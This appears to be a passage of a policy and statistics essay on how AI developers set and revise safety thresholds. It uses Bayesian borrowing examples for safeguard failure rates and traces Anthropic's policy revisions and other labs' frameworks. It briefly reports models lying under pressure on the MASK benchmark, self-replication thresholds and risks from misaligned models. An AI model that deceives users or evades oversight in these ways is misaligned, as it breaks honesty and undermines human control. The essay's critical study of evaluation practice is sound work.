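Suppose graders disagree about whether two of the four safeguard failures were harmful, so the new count could be 4 or 2. The developer could borrow from the safer earlier model (2 failures in 200), the riskier one (10 in 200), both or neither. It could also give the old attempts full or half weight. That makes 14 analyses, with these average failure rates:

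| Earlier evidence | If 4 failures count | If 2 failures count |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0% | 2.0% |
| Safer model, weight 1/2 | 2.5% | 1.5% |
| Safer model, weight 1 | 2.0% | 1.3% |
| Riskier model, weight 1/2 | 4.5% | 3.5% |
| Riskier model, weight 1 | 4.7% | 4.0% |
| Both models, weight 1/2 | 3.3% | 2.7% |
| Both models, weight 1 | 3.2% | 2.8% |

Half of the analyses give a result below the 3% threshold. The choice between half and full weight never changes the verdict, so nobody needs to argue about it. The dispute is about whether the two doubtful answers were harmful and which earlier models are relevant. If all four failures count, the model passes only if the developer ignores the riskier earlier model.

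The share of analyses that pass is not the probability that the model is safe, because some combinations are more plausible than others. A developer could also inflate that share by adding weights of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 for the safer model. This would add eight passes and no failures, raising the share from 50% to 68% without new evidence. The seven failures would remain, so readers should look at which choices produce them.

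### The worst prior that fits the stated beliefs

Engineers who assess safety-critical software have developed a more cautious method called conservative Bayesian inference. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) credits Bishop and colleagues with introducing it, partly because assessors find it hard to write a full prior that expresses everything they believe and nothing more. Assessors can usually state one or two beliefs. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) explains that the method considers every prior that fits those beliefs and reports the least favourable result.

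Suppose a developer is 90% sure before testing that a safeguard's failure rate is at most 1%, and will commit to nothing else. It then runs 100 attacks and all of them fail to get through. To find the lowest possible probability that the rate is at most 3%, the method puts the 90% on a rate of exactly 1%, which explains the clean results least well within the stated range. It puts the other 10% just above 3%, where it does the most damage. The posterior probability is then

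0.9 × 0.99¹⁰⁰ / (0.9 × 0.99¹⁰⁰ + 0.1 × 0.97¹⁰⁰) ≈ 0.986.

Every other prior that fits the stated belief gives at least this much, so the developer can't gain by adjusting the prior's shape after the test.

The method can also be too pessimistic to use. If one of the 100 attacks gets through, the guaranteed probability falls to zero. This is because the stated belief allows a failure rate of zero, so the worst prior puts all 90% on that rate, which a single failure rules out. If the developer could also say that the rate is certainly no lower than 0.1%, the guarantee would be about 85%. The developer would need a good reason for that extra belief, especially if it thought of the belief only after the failure.

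Analysts also have to find the worst prior for the exact question they are asking. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of autonomous vehicles, shows that no prior is worst for every question. An analyst who finds the worst prior for one question and uses it for another will be too optimistic. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako (2025) works out the worst cases for a different question, how likely the software is to run without failure in future.

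Salako and Zhao also deal with tests whose results may be correlated. AI developers need this because testers often try many variations of one attack, and a hundred variations provide less evidence than a hundred unrelated attacks.

### Who decides what is reasonable

All these tools still depend on somebody's judgement of what is reasonable, and a developer that knows the results can choose the range to fit them. In the conservative example with no failures, the developer is 95% sure that the rate is at most 3% only if it was at least 71% sure beforehand that the rate was at most 1%. A developer that was 60% sure beforehand might, after seeing the results, remember being 75% sure.

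The belimumab reviewers faced a milder version of this problem. They judged a weight of at least 0.55 to be reasonable, which is exactly the weight needed for a result in the drug's favour. Their judgement may well have been right, but it would be more convincing if they had written down a weight before seeing the results. They could have done this even after the trial ended, before anyone calculated the tipping point.

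The objection is weakest when a choice has natural limits. A weight runs from 0 to 1, so a developer can show the whole range and let readers judge. The width of a vague prior has no such limits, and neither does the list of earlier models that might be relevant. For these choices, the developer could record outer limits before the test and choose within them afterwards. This is still pre-specification, though it requires much less foresight than the strict view does.

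Another answer is to let somebody else set the range. FDA chose the grid of weights for belimumab, so the company could not leave out the unfavourable ones. But a regulator can also change its reasoning. Gelman and colleagues cite a survey of 912 FDA applications, which found that some approvals after a further review reflected only new interpretations of existing evidence.

Readers can also extend the range themselves if the developer publishes its raw counts and code, but they can't correct for a batch of attacks that the developer never reported.

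## The case for revising thresholds, and what developers have revised

The fourth view is that developers should revise their thresholds as they learn more about the risks. Unlike a 3% limit on failures, which is a choice about acceptable risk, most thresholds for frontier models describe a capability that somebody expected to be dangerous, often years before any model had it. Later evidence can show that the description was too vague to apply or that it described the wrong capability.

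Anthropic has revised its framework eight times since 2023 and logs the changes publicly, so its record is the easiest to check.

### Why Anthropic rewrote its policy

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, was based on if-then commitments. If a model reached a stated capability, Anthropic would have to put a stated set of safeguards in place before going further. Anthropic called these sets AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-3, for example, combines stronger protection against model theft and filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons.

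In February 2026 Anthropic replaced much of this with version 3.0. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) reported that capability levels set in advance had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models now pass most of the biology tests that it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests isn't strong evidence that the risk is high. Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous, largely because more powerful models had come out before such studies could finish. The company applied the extra safeguards anyway. However, it had hoped to use the thresholds to persuade rivals and governments to act, and its uncertainty weakened that case.

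The old policy also gave the company a reason not to declare a threshold crossed, as Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, argues in a personal account of the change (Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*). The loss-based method from the FDA draft can illustrate this incentive. If a missed crossing is nine times as bad as a needless declaration, a company that minimises its expected loss should declare the threshold crossed once it thinks the probability is above 1/10. If declaring forces a pause that makes a needless declaration nine times as bad as before, the company should wait until the probability is above 9/18, or 50%. A company therefore wants more evidence before it declares a crossing when the consequences of declaring are harsher.

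Anthropic's other main argument is about rivals. Under its old policy, it promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable, whatever other developers did. Anthropic argues that if one company pauses while others carry on with weak protections, the total risk may not fall, and the company that paused can no longer do safety research on the best models. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen", but it changed its promise because it considers the situation likely enough to prepare for.

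Some of the safeguards Anthropic might have needed later also looked impossible for a single company to implement. The research organisation RAND describes a security standard, SL5, that would stop priority operations by the world's most capable hackers. RAND considers SL5 unattainable at present and expects developers would need help from national security agencies to reach it. Anthropic could have defined its higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat their purpose.

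Version 3.0 instead separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic also promises a Risk Report every three to six months and a published list of safety goals. It will grade itself on those goals but doesn't treat them as binding.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework already allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Because this rule was stated in advance and depends on a rival's release rather than OpenAI's own test scores, it is harder to abuse than a threshold rewritten after a bad result. But OpenAI decides whether a rival's safeguards are comparable,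 and the rule sets no numerical limit on how far the requirements may fall.

### What the critics answered

The most detailed outside assessment, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, came from Williams and Freund, two researchers at GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI. They were mostly negative at first because Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause. They argue that a pause would have been a credible signal that the risks were serious, and might have moved governments and other companies to act. A report that calls the risk unacceptable but defends releasing the model would not get the same reaction. This is a good reply to the argument about rivals, because a costly pause is one of the few ways a single company can change what the others do.

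Williams and Freund also think Anthropic could have bound itself in less burdensome ways, such as by guaranteeing minimum spending on its safety goals or requiring board approval to deploy models above a certain capability. If regulation is the only way to solve the problem of rivals, they say, Anthropic should campaign harder for it.

They nevertheless ended up more favourable to the change. If Anthropic had kept the commitment, it could have paused, which they already thought unlikely, or used its escape clause, which would have given it a reason to argue that its models added little risk even if they added a lot. They thought it better for a company to drop a promise openly than to keep one it won't honour. They also noted that Anthropic had not lowered any safeguard already in place. Their conclusion depends on the guess that Anthropic would not have paused, which was never tested.

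People disagree about how firm the promise was. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) calls the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards. But even the 2023 version let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version required only that another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. This large change is missing from the summary of version 2.0 in Anthropic's changelog.

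Karnofsky accepts that people could easily think Anthropic had bound itself not to change course, and he holds the company responsible for that impression. Critics replied that Anthropic's staff had encouraged the impression, and that people had chosen careers partly because of the promise. Karnofsky had always expected the first version of the policy to change a great deal. That is a reasonable expectation for a new kind of policy, but a reader of the 2023 version could expect many changes of detail without expecting Anthropic to drop its main promise.

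Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, takes a middle position. Mowshowitz accepts that developers would have to write only weak rules if they could never loosen them, but wants a much higher bar for changes, above all when a pending event prompts them. Mowshowitz also thinks a company should sometimes honour a threshold even when crossing it seems harmless. In practice, Mowshowitz expects developers to edit a threshold that a harmless model technically crosses, and to treat a plainly dangerous model as having crossed one even when it technically hasn't. If so, the written thresholds do little to constrain developers, and safety depends on the judgement of the people who apply them.

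### Eight revisions of one policy

Readers can use Anthropic's changelog to compare each change with what the company knew at the time. The last column of the table below shows how each change affected what Anthropic had to do, regardless of why the company made it.

| Version | Main changes | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | No more pre-specified tests; less frequent testing; a new threshold for AI research | Mostly looser |
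| 2.1, March 2025 | New threshold for state weapons programmes; no duty to define the next level's tests in advance | Mixed |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Security standard excludes more insiders | Looser |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No implied pause; one threshold for AI research instead of two; regular Risk Reports | Looser on safeguards, stricter on disclosure |
| 3.1, April 2026 | "Doubling" means the pace of AI progress, not researchers' productivity | Looser |
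| 3.2, April 2026 | The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside review | Stricter |
| 3.3, May 2026 | New definition of the threshold for novel weapons | Mixed |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Doubling must also beat the fastest past pace; more disclosure of redactions | Looser on the threshold, mixed on disclosure |

#### Version 2.0 and the end of pre-specified tests

The first version of Anthropic's policy relied on tests chosen beforehand, which its board would have had to approve. Version 2.0 dropped this pre-specification and instead required an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. Anthropic argued that predefined tests could miss new risks or give warnings too early, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. The new rule is stricter in that it puts the burden of proof on the developer, but it also lets the developer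 choose its evidence after seeing the results.

In its published log of updates, Anthropic (2026) admitted four ways it had fallen short of the first policy. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and had replaced the placeholder tasks that the policy specified for measuring autonomy. Some tests did not use basic techniques for getting a model's best performance. In one area, the tests were not designed to establish the required safety margin, a sixfold increase in effective computing power.

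Anthropic then extended the interval between tests from three months to six and removed the fixed sixfold margin. It had missed both requirements before loosening them, which it disclosed, and it judged that the lapses had posed minimal risk. Its explanation for removing the margin is the stronger one. By its own account, nobody could measure the margin with confidence, so the company couldn't follow the rule. Testing every three months was possible but demanding, and Anthropic said it had led teams to rush.

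The same revision changed what happened when a model could copy itself and survive without human help. That ability would have triggered ASL-3 under the first policy, but under version 2.0 it triggered more tests and faster preparation. Anthropic had concluded that the ability, at the level first described, didn't need ASL-3. This change favoured release, while the new threshold for AI research added an obligation.

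#### Versions 2.1 and 2.2, before Claude Opus 4

With version 2.1, Anthropic ended its commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it had models at the level below. It explained that thresholds don't fall into neat levels. Seven weeks later, it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected at ASL-3. Under the old commitment, it would have needed to define tests for ASL-4 by then.

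Version 2.2 took effect on May 14, 2025, eight days before the release of Opus 4. Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard already did not require protection against "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning highly skilled employees working for a government. The new version extended this exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. This made release easier, because Anthropic could claim to meet ASL-3 without showing that it could stop such people from stealing the model.

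Anthropic argued that the danger at this level came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and that this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (a single method of getting past the safeguards on almost any request) than through theft. It added that few employees would be able to steal the model. This is only partly convincing, because one thief who put the model online could also give large numbers of people access to it without safeguards.

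Public records show when Anthropic made the change, but not why. Anthropic's previous major model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had come out 87 days before Opus 4. A revision on a random day in that period would fall in the last eight days about 9% of the time, so the date alone is weak evidence of motive. The content is more suggestive, because the change relaxed the standard Anthropic was about to apply. But an honest team would also find most of a standard's faults when it first tried to apply it. Dated drafts could distinguish these explanations if they showed when Anthropic first noticed the problem and whether it knew by then that Opus 4 would need ASL-3.

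#### Version 3.0 and the entry-level researcher

Until February 2026, one of Anthropic's thresholds applied to a model that could do the whole job of an entry-level researcher working remotely for the company. If a model had crossed it, Anthropic would have had to explain in an affirmative case how it had reduced the risk from models with misaligned goals. In the system card released with Claude Opus 4.6 on February 5, Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, but that this was increasingly hard to rule out. On February 10, it repeated that conclusion and called the necessary assessments "more subjective than we would like".

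Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the threshold with a single, much higher one, which applies to AI that could compress two years of progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. Anthropic recommends that every developer make a strong safety argument at that point, but it no longer promises to do so unilaterally.

Version 3.0 came 19 days after the verdict on Opus 4.6. A complete rewrite takes longer than that, so the verdict can't have prompted it. But the same difficulty had already come up with the previous model, Opus 4.5, and Anthropic knew about it while rewriting the policy. It had responded cautiously then, by promising a sabotage risk report for every clearly more capable model, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. It published the report for Opus 4.6 on February 10, five days after the system card. The change therefore removed an obligation whose purpose these reports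 already partly served.

#### Versions 3.1 and 3.4, and what counts as doubling

The new threshold in version 3.0 could mean either that AI doubles the pace at which models improve or that it doubles researchers' productivity. In April, Anthropic specified that it meant the pace. Doubling the pace is harder, because researchers who get twice as much done don't necessarily make progress twice as fast. If a normal year multiplies effective computing power by 9, a doubled pace means multiplying it by 81 in one year.

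The choice mattered because the median estimate in the staff survey for Opus 4.6 was that the model had raised productivity by 100%. Under the interpretation that makes the threshold easier to reach, Anthropic might already have been there. But the original wording was about years of AI progress, which fits Anthropic's interpretation better, so it is fair to call this a clarification, though one that favoured the company.

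Version 3.4, from July, added a second comparison. Let *r* be the pace that Anthropic observes or expects, *r*₀ the pace it would expect now without significant help from AI, and *r*₁ the fastest pace it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. The threshold now requires

*r* ≥ 2 × max(*r*₀, *r*₁).

It must also be plausible that automated research explains much of the doubling, and likely that the trend will lead to even faster progress.

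Suppose that, without help from AI, models once improved by 10 points a year on some index but would now improve by only 5 because other sources of progress have weakened. If AI keeps the pace at 10, it has doubled what progress would otherwise have been. That wouldn't cross the threshold in version 3.4, which would require a pace of 20. Anthropic argues that the threshold is meant to catch AI improving itself faster and faster, and that a steady pace might stay steady. That reason is sensible, but the change also makes the threshold harder to cross.

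Version 3.4 took effect on July 8. In its August risk report, Anthropic assessed the models it had on July 15 and described the changed thresholds near the start. It concluded that the acceleration was below a factor of 2. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), METR, which saw the private version, calculated that the report's figures implied a factor of 1.97.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low but finds it plausible that the July models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models hadn't. With the estimate so close to 2, small differences in the choice of baseline could change the conclusion. Outsiders can't test this properly because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D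 Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

#### Version 3.3 and novel weapons

In May, Anthropic redefined CB-2, its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The earlier definition covered models that could significantly help a capable team make weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. The new definition covers models that can functionally replace the few experts such a team would otherwise have to recruit. Mowshowitz considers expert replacement a reasonable main scenario but worries that Anthropic will overlook other routes to a weapon.

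The revision also widened the threshold in one respect, because harm comparable to COVID-19 is now enough to meet it. The net effect depends on the model. A model that gives experts a great deal of help but can't replace them might have crossed the old threshold but would stay below the new one. Judging a model under both wordings would show whether the change mattered for its release, just as an analyst who revises a prior can report the result under both priors.

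### Verdicts after the tests ran out

Developers can also move a threshold in practice without editing it, by changing the evidence they use to decide whether a model has crossed it. They have to change that evidence when models reach the top of the scale on existing tests.

In the system card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported that the model had saturated most of its automated tests of AI research ability. Its verdict on whether the model had crossed the threshold for this ability rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought that better tools could turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. These employees knew the model well, but they worked for the company that wanted to release it. The sample was also small, so even with no yes answers, up to about 17% of similar employees might have said yes. A survey like this is stronger evidence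 if the developer states beforehand how many yes answers would mean the model had crossed the threshold.

For Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, Anthropic cited METR's findings as consistent with its own verdict. But METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee (METR, 2026). METR ran a few tests itself over ten working days. It could have found the evidence unconvincing, so its agreement gives the verdict some support, but that agreement isn't an independent measurement.

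Google DeepMind built a harder set of cybersecurity challenges after its older set became too easy. Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, solved nearly all of the hard challenges in the older set but completed none in the new set from start to finish. Google concluded that the model had reached the company's early-warning level for cyberattacks but not the threshold itself. A harder test is the right remedy for a saturated one, but a developer that writes a new test whenever a model passes the old one could postpone a verdict indefinitely unless it records what a pass on the new test will mean.

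The November card for Claude Mythos 5.2 shows how much the assessment of a model can depend on which measure the developer emphasises. Teams of experts used the model on difficult biological tasks, and graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without it, nearly double the 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. In one of the two scenarios, 13 of the 16 participants thought that without the model they couldn't have finished within the 16 hours allowed. Yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still misjudged which ideas were new. Mowshowitz doubts that this method would catch a dangerous model in advance, because each new model is only a modest improvement on the last.

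### Numbers and categories at other companies

xAI has one of the few numerical limits. The final version of its framework, dated August 20, 2025, requires a model to be dishonest in fewer than half of its answers on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. Grok 4 had been available since July 9, and its model card, which reports a rate of 43%, has the same date as the framework. The final framework therefore can't show that xAI chose the limit before it knew Grok 4's score.

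The limit did predate Grok 4.1, which xAI released that November, so the model's score of 49% in reasoning mode passed a rule fixed beforehand. But on a test of 1,000 questions, that score would leave an analyst only about 74% sure that the true rate was below 50%. A model that lies almost half the time could also pass easily if the sample were large enough, so setting the limit early doesn't make it demanding.

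When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it also stopped tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk and moved the issue to its usage rules. Two months earlier it had rated GPT-4.5 "medium" for persuasion, one step below the level that would have prevented its release. The change removed a limit that could have blocked a later model's release, though nobody has shown that OpenAI had such a model in mind. Google, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025.

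### Thresholds that developers treated as crossed

Developers have also applied stricter safeguards before they were sure that a model needed them. Anthropic had not shown that Opus 4 had reached the threshold for weapons, but it protected the model at ASL-3 because it could no longer rule this out. A cautious success criterion would require the same decision. A fair account of Anthropic's conduct has to include both the relaxed security standard in that release and the precautionary decision to apply it.

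OpenAI took the same approach in July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology without definite evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. In February 2026 it did the same for cybersecurity with GPT-5.3-Codex. Google added safeguards to Gemini 2.5 Deep Think in August 2025 after the model reached an early-warning level for weapons. These decisions cost the companies money and annoyed some legitimate users, so they are better evidence of caution than a promise about future models.

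Anthropic has also raised a risk rating after bad news. In its September card, it put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models at "low" instead of "very low", citing uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. It still released the model.

In November, Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. The sequence is well documented because the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. On October 26, it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On November 2, it added that this had already happened and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its estimate on November 5, and AP (2026) reported that day that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. On November 9, in its card for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic still put that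 model below the threshold, with some uncertainty. The next day, it told investors that it had met the threshold, based on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress.

The two statements are compatible. Anthropic's policy allows it to count a doubling that it expects as well as one that it observes. Zinner explains that this is useful because benchmark scores show faster progress only after the research that caused it is over, so a rule based only on observed scores would always take effect too late.

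Karnofsky's argument about incentives would also predict the declaration. Under version 3.0 and its successors, crossing the threshold mainly commits Anthropic to security projects, close monitoring of its own AI development and outside review of its reports. It doesn't by itself require a pause. Anthropic lightened the consequences in February and declared the threshold met in November. But it may have had other reasons for the declaration, since companies that sell shares can face legal penalties for hiding important risks, and METR had just published an estimate close to 2. One case isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations, just as the date of version 2.2 isn't enough to prove a motive for loosening a standard.

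Outsiders can't check the forecast either. Anthropic included it in the material that METR could not discuss publicly, and hasn't told investors which future models the forecast covers, how much acceleration it expects or when. The wording of the threshold had not changed between the declaration and December 2, when Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as its current policy.

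## Does data-driven weighting remove data dredging or move it?

A developer that uses a formula to compute the weight can't adjust the weight to suit the result. But the developer still chooses the formula, and reasonable formulas differ enormously in how many unsafe safeguards they pass. The following invented example is small enough that anyone can work out what each formula does with every possible result.

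### An invented safeguard test

Suppose a safeguard passes if there is a more than 95% probability that its failure rate is below 5%. Earlier models failed 2 times in 200 attempts, and the new model fails 3 times in 60. The developer uses a robust mixture prior that puts a starting weight *w* on Beta(2, 198), from the old record, and the rest on a flat Beta(1, 1).

With no borrowing, the posterior is Beta(4, 58), which gives a probability of 0.36 that the rate is below 5%. With full borrowing it is Beta(5, 255), which gives 0.997. Any other starting weight gives a blend of the two. The old record gave 3 failures a probability of 0.029 and the flat prior gave them 0.016, so the result is 1.76 times as probable under the old record. A starting weight of 0.5 therefore rises to 1.76/2.76, or about 0.64, and the final probability is

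0.64 × 0.997 + 0.36 × 0.36 ≈ 0.77.

| Starting weight on the old record | Probability that the rate is below 5% | Pass? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.36 | No |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | No |
| 0.9 | 0.96 | Yes |
| 1 | 0.997 | Yes |

The verdict changes from fail to pass at a weight of about 0.88. After seeing the 3 failures, a developer could pass the safeguard by claiming it had already been 90% sure that the old record applied. It could also keep the weight at 0.5 and lower the required probability to 0.75.

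Suppose that, instead of choosing the weight, the developer registers a rule that sets it to whichever value makes the new data most probable, as in empirical Bayes. The probability of the data is *w* × *m*₁ + (1 − *w*) × *m*₀, where *m*₁ is their probability under the old record and *m*₀ is their probability under the flat prior. This is linear in *w*, so the best-fitting weight is always 0 or 1. With 3 failures, the old record fits better, so the weight is 1 and the safeguard passes with a probability of 0.997.

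With 4 failures, the result is 0.49 times as probable under the old record as under the flat prior, so the best-fit weight drops to 0. The probability that the failure rate is below 5% drops to 0.19. One more failure in 60 attempts moves the developer from near certainty that the safeguard is good enough to a strong suspicion that it isn't. Nobody chose either weight after the test, but a single failure is too little evidence to justify such a large change.

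### How often each rule gives a false pass

Each of these rules amounts to a maximum number of failures in 60 attempts. The table shows how often safeguards with different true failure rates would pass. The first two safeguards should not pass, because their failure rates are at least 5%.

| Rule | Failures allowed | Passes at a true rate of 5% | Passes at 10% | Passes at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
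| No borrowing | 0 | 4.6% | 0.2% | 55% |
| Fixed starting weight of 0.5 | 1 | 19% | 1.4% | 88% |
| Best-fit weight | 3 | 65% | 14% | 99.7% |
| Any weight, chosen afterwards | 5 | 92% | 44% | over 99.9% |

Without borrowing, one failure lowers the probability to 0.82, so a test passes only if it has no failures. A safeguard that fails 5% of the time has a 4.6% chance (0.95⁶⁰) of getting through 60 attempts without a failure. With a starting weight of 0.5, a test with one failure still passes, but two failures lower the probability to 0.94, which is just too low to pass. The best-fit rule counts the old record in full for up to three failures and ignores it after that.

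A developer that chooses afterwards can always use full weight, which passes up to five failures and only just rejects six (0.949).

The best-fit rule offers some protection compared with full weight, especially against a safeguard that is well over the limit. But at a 5% failure rate, it gives more than three times as many false passes as the fixed starting weight of 0.5. Sixty attempts are often too few to distinguish a failure rate of 5% from one of 1%, and the best-fit rule borrows everything when there is no clear disagreement.

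Lowering the required probability from 0.95 to 0.75 while keeping the weight at 0.5 also allows three failures, so it also gives 65% false passes. A reader might immediately object to the lower probability but accept the best-fit weight as objective, even though the two changes pass exactly the same results.

### Why borrowing can't raise power for free

The last column of the table shows the benefit of borrowing: a safeguard with a failure rate of 1%, which deserves to pass, is more likely to do so. In a clinical trial, the corresponding probability is called power. *Power gains by using external information in clinical trials* (Kopp-Schneider, Calderazzo and Wiesenfarth, 2019) proves that in many common designs, gaining power by borrowing always brings more false positives.

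By the time of the new trial, the old data are fixed. They can affect which new results count as a success, but only the new results can still vary. Any borrowing rule, however elaborate, is therefore just a list of new results that count as a success. For many simple tests, one such list is the best possible at a given type I error rate, because no other list with the same or a lower error rate detects any real effect more often. Statisticians call this the uniformly most powerful test. A borrowing rule that keeps to the same error rate can at best match it, whether its weight is fixed or adapts to the data.

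In the safeguard example, the best lists all set a maximum number of failures. A developer could reach the same verdicts without the old record by lowering the probability it requires. Requiring 0.80 instead of 0.95 would allow one failure, 0.30 would allow three, and 0.05 would allow five. The best-fit weight gives the same verdicts as ignoring the old record and passing a safeguard that is only 30% likely to meet the limit.

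Kopp-Schneider, Wiesenfarth and Calderazzo (2023), in *Simulating and reporting frequentist operating characteristics of clinical trials*, recommend this kind of comparison. They find the type I error rate of the test with borrowing, then give the test without borrowing the same rate and compare the power of the two tests. The sequential design by Mariani and colleagues includes a similar check. It reports the threshold for the borrowing analysis alongside the threshold that would reproduce the verdict without borrowing.

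A developer with a starting weight of 0.5 can bring false passes back down to 4.6% by requiring a probability of 0.99. That threshold allows no failures, and good safeguards pass 55% of the time, the same as without borrowing.

Kopp-Schneider and colleagues illustrate the result with a planned trial in 40 children. The drug is of interest if more than 20% of children respond, and 12 of 40 adults responded in an earlier trial. An ordinary test at the 5% level requires 13 responses. If the team borrows the adult data and requires a posterior probability of 0.95, it needs 12 responses with a half-weight power prior, a robust mixture or a hierarchical model, and 11 with an empirical Bayes weight.

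If the true response rate is 20%, at least 13 children respond in 4% of trials, at least 12 in 9% and at least 11 in 16%. If the true rate is 30%, as observed in adults, these figures are 42%, 56% and 69%. The extra power comes entirely from accepting fewer responses. When the team raises the required probability enough to control the errors, every one of these methods again requires 13 responses.

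They also construct a deliberately extreme rule, which uses a larger set of adult data only if the response rates in children and adults match exactly. With its threshold adjusted to keep errors below 5%, this rule approves the drug after 12 responses but rejects it after 13, 14 or 15. Letting the children's results determine whether to use the adult data can be worse than ignoring the adult data.

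Borrowing still makes the final decision more likely to be right if the old record applies. For this reason, Kopp-Schneider and colleagues think trials should sometimes accept a higher type I error rate. They think the main question is whether the prior information deserves trust.

### Trials with a control group

The safeguard example has no control group. Borrowing can work better in a trial that has one, if the old data cover only control patients, because the added patients make the comparison more precise. When the old and new controls are very similar, borrowing can both reduce false positives and raise power.

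*Information borrowing in Bayesian clinical trials* (Weru, Kopp-Schneider and colleagues, 2024) measured how similar the old and new controls have to be. In one simulated design, each group had 20 patients, the team could borrow 15 old controls, and the mixture had a starting weight of 0.5. Without borrowing, the type I error rate was 2.5% and power was 75%. When the old and new controls differed by at most a tenth of a standard deviation, the error rate stayed below 2.4% and the gain in power reached 9.8%. When they could differ by as much as half a standard deviation, the error rate could reach 5.2% and the largest gain in power was 0.8%.

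This could help AI developers in trials that compare novices who have access to a model with novices who don't. A company could borrow the group without access from an earlier trial. But it would need good reason to believe that the earlier novices were very similar to the later ones, and a small trial gives little evidence of that. The later novices might have better search engines or more experience with AI.

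Another exception arises when the borrowed results are also new. Basket trials test one drug in several groups of patients at once, and no single test is best for every possible pattern of effects across the groups. *How to optimize dynamic borrowing in basket trials* (2026) explains that researchers can therefore tune the borrowing to the patterns they care about most. A developer that tests several models side by side is in a similar position. But the paper warns that most borrowing methods are not designed to control type I error, and suggests that a conventional multiple-testing procedure may be better when that control must be strict.

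### A cap on the extra errors

If borrowing means accepting more errors, a sponsor could at least state the limit in advance. *Principled type I error rate inflation in two-arm clinical trial designs* (Calderazzo, Wiesenfarth and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to do this for trials that borrow a control group. A limit matters because with full borrowing the type I error rate can approach 100% as the true rates in the old and new control groups move apart.

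They start by translating the borrowing analysis into an ordinary significance test. For any result in the new control group, they find the significance level *κ* at which the ordinary test would give the same verdict as full borrowing. The trial then uses

max(min(*κ*, upper cap), lower cap).

The trial borrows in full while *κ* lies between the caps. If *κ* exceeds the upper cap, the trial applies the ordinary test at the capped level, which limits false positives. The lower cap limits the loss of power when the old controls make the drug look worse. In the simulations, the ordinary test had a level of 2.5%, the upper cap was 7.5%, and the lower cap was 1%.

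In a second version, the trial gradually returns to no borrowing as the conflict grows. This version has two more settings, which control how far apart the control groups must be before the old data become irrelevant and how quickly the borrowing fades. Calderazzo and colleagues acknowledge that all these settings act together, and that with some choices the error rate may never reach the caps. They think sponsors and regulators should agree on the caps.

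A cap on false positives is easier to discuss than a weight, since most people can form an opinion about whether 7.5% is too high. But in a trial with a control group, a cap leaves some choices open, because borrowing methods with the same maximum false positive rate can lead to approval for different results.

For tests without a control group, such as the safeguard test, Calderazzo and Kopp-Schneider (2022) developed a simpler version, in which a cap on false passes restricts after-the-fact choices much more. If a developer promised at most 20% false passes at a true failure rate of 5%, no choice of prior, weight or similarity measure could let a safeguard pass with more than one failure in 60, so the developer would have to defend only the 20% cap. A bad past record could still make the test stricter.

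Friede and Röver (2026), in *Discussion on "Principled type I error rate inflation"*, object to the error rate behind the caps. To calculate it, an analyst fixes both the old data and the true rate in the control group, and lets only the new data vary. But under the model, the old data came from that same true rate, so the two should rarely be far apart. In one of the simulated designs, a gap of more than 0.77 standard deviations between the old and new control averages would already look suspicious. Friede and Röver argue that an error rate calculated for a much larger gap describes a situation in which the model is wrong.

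If analysts worry that the old data don't apply, Friede and Röver would rather they put this worry into the model. For example, the analysts could give the old controls their own true rate and state how far it might be from the new controls' rate. Friede and Röver find it odd to respond to a doubtful model by "tinkering with decision thresholds".

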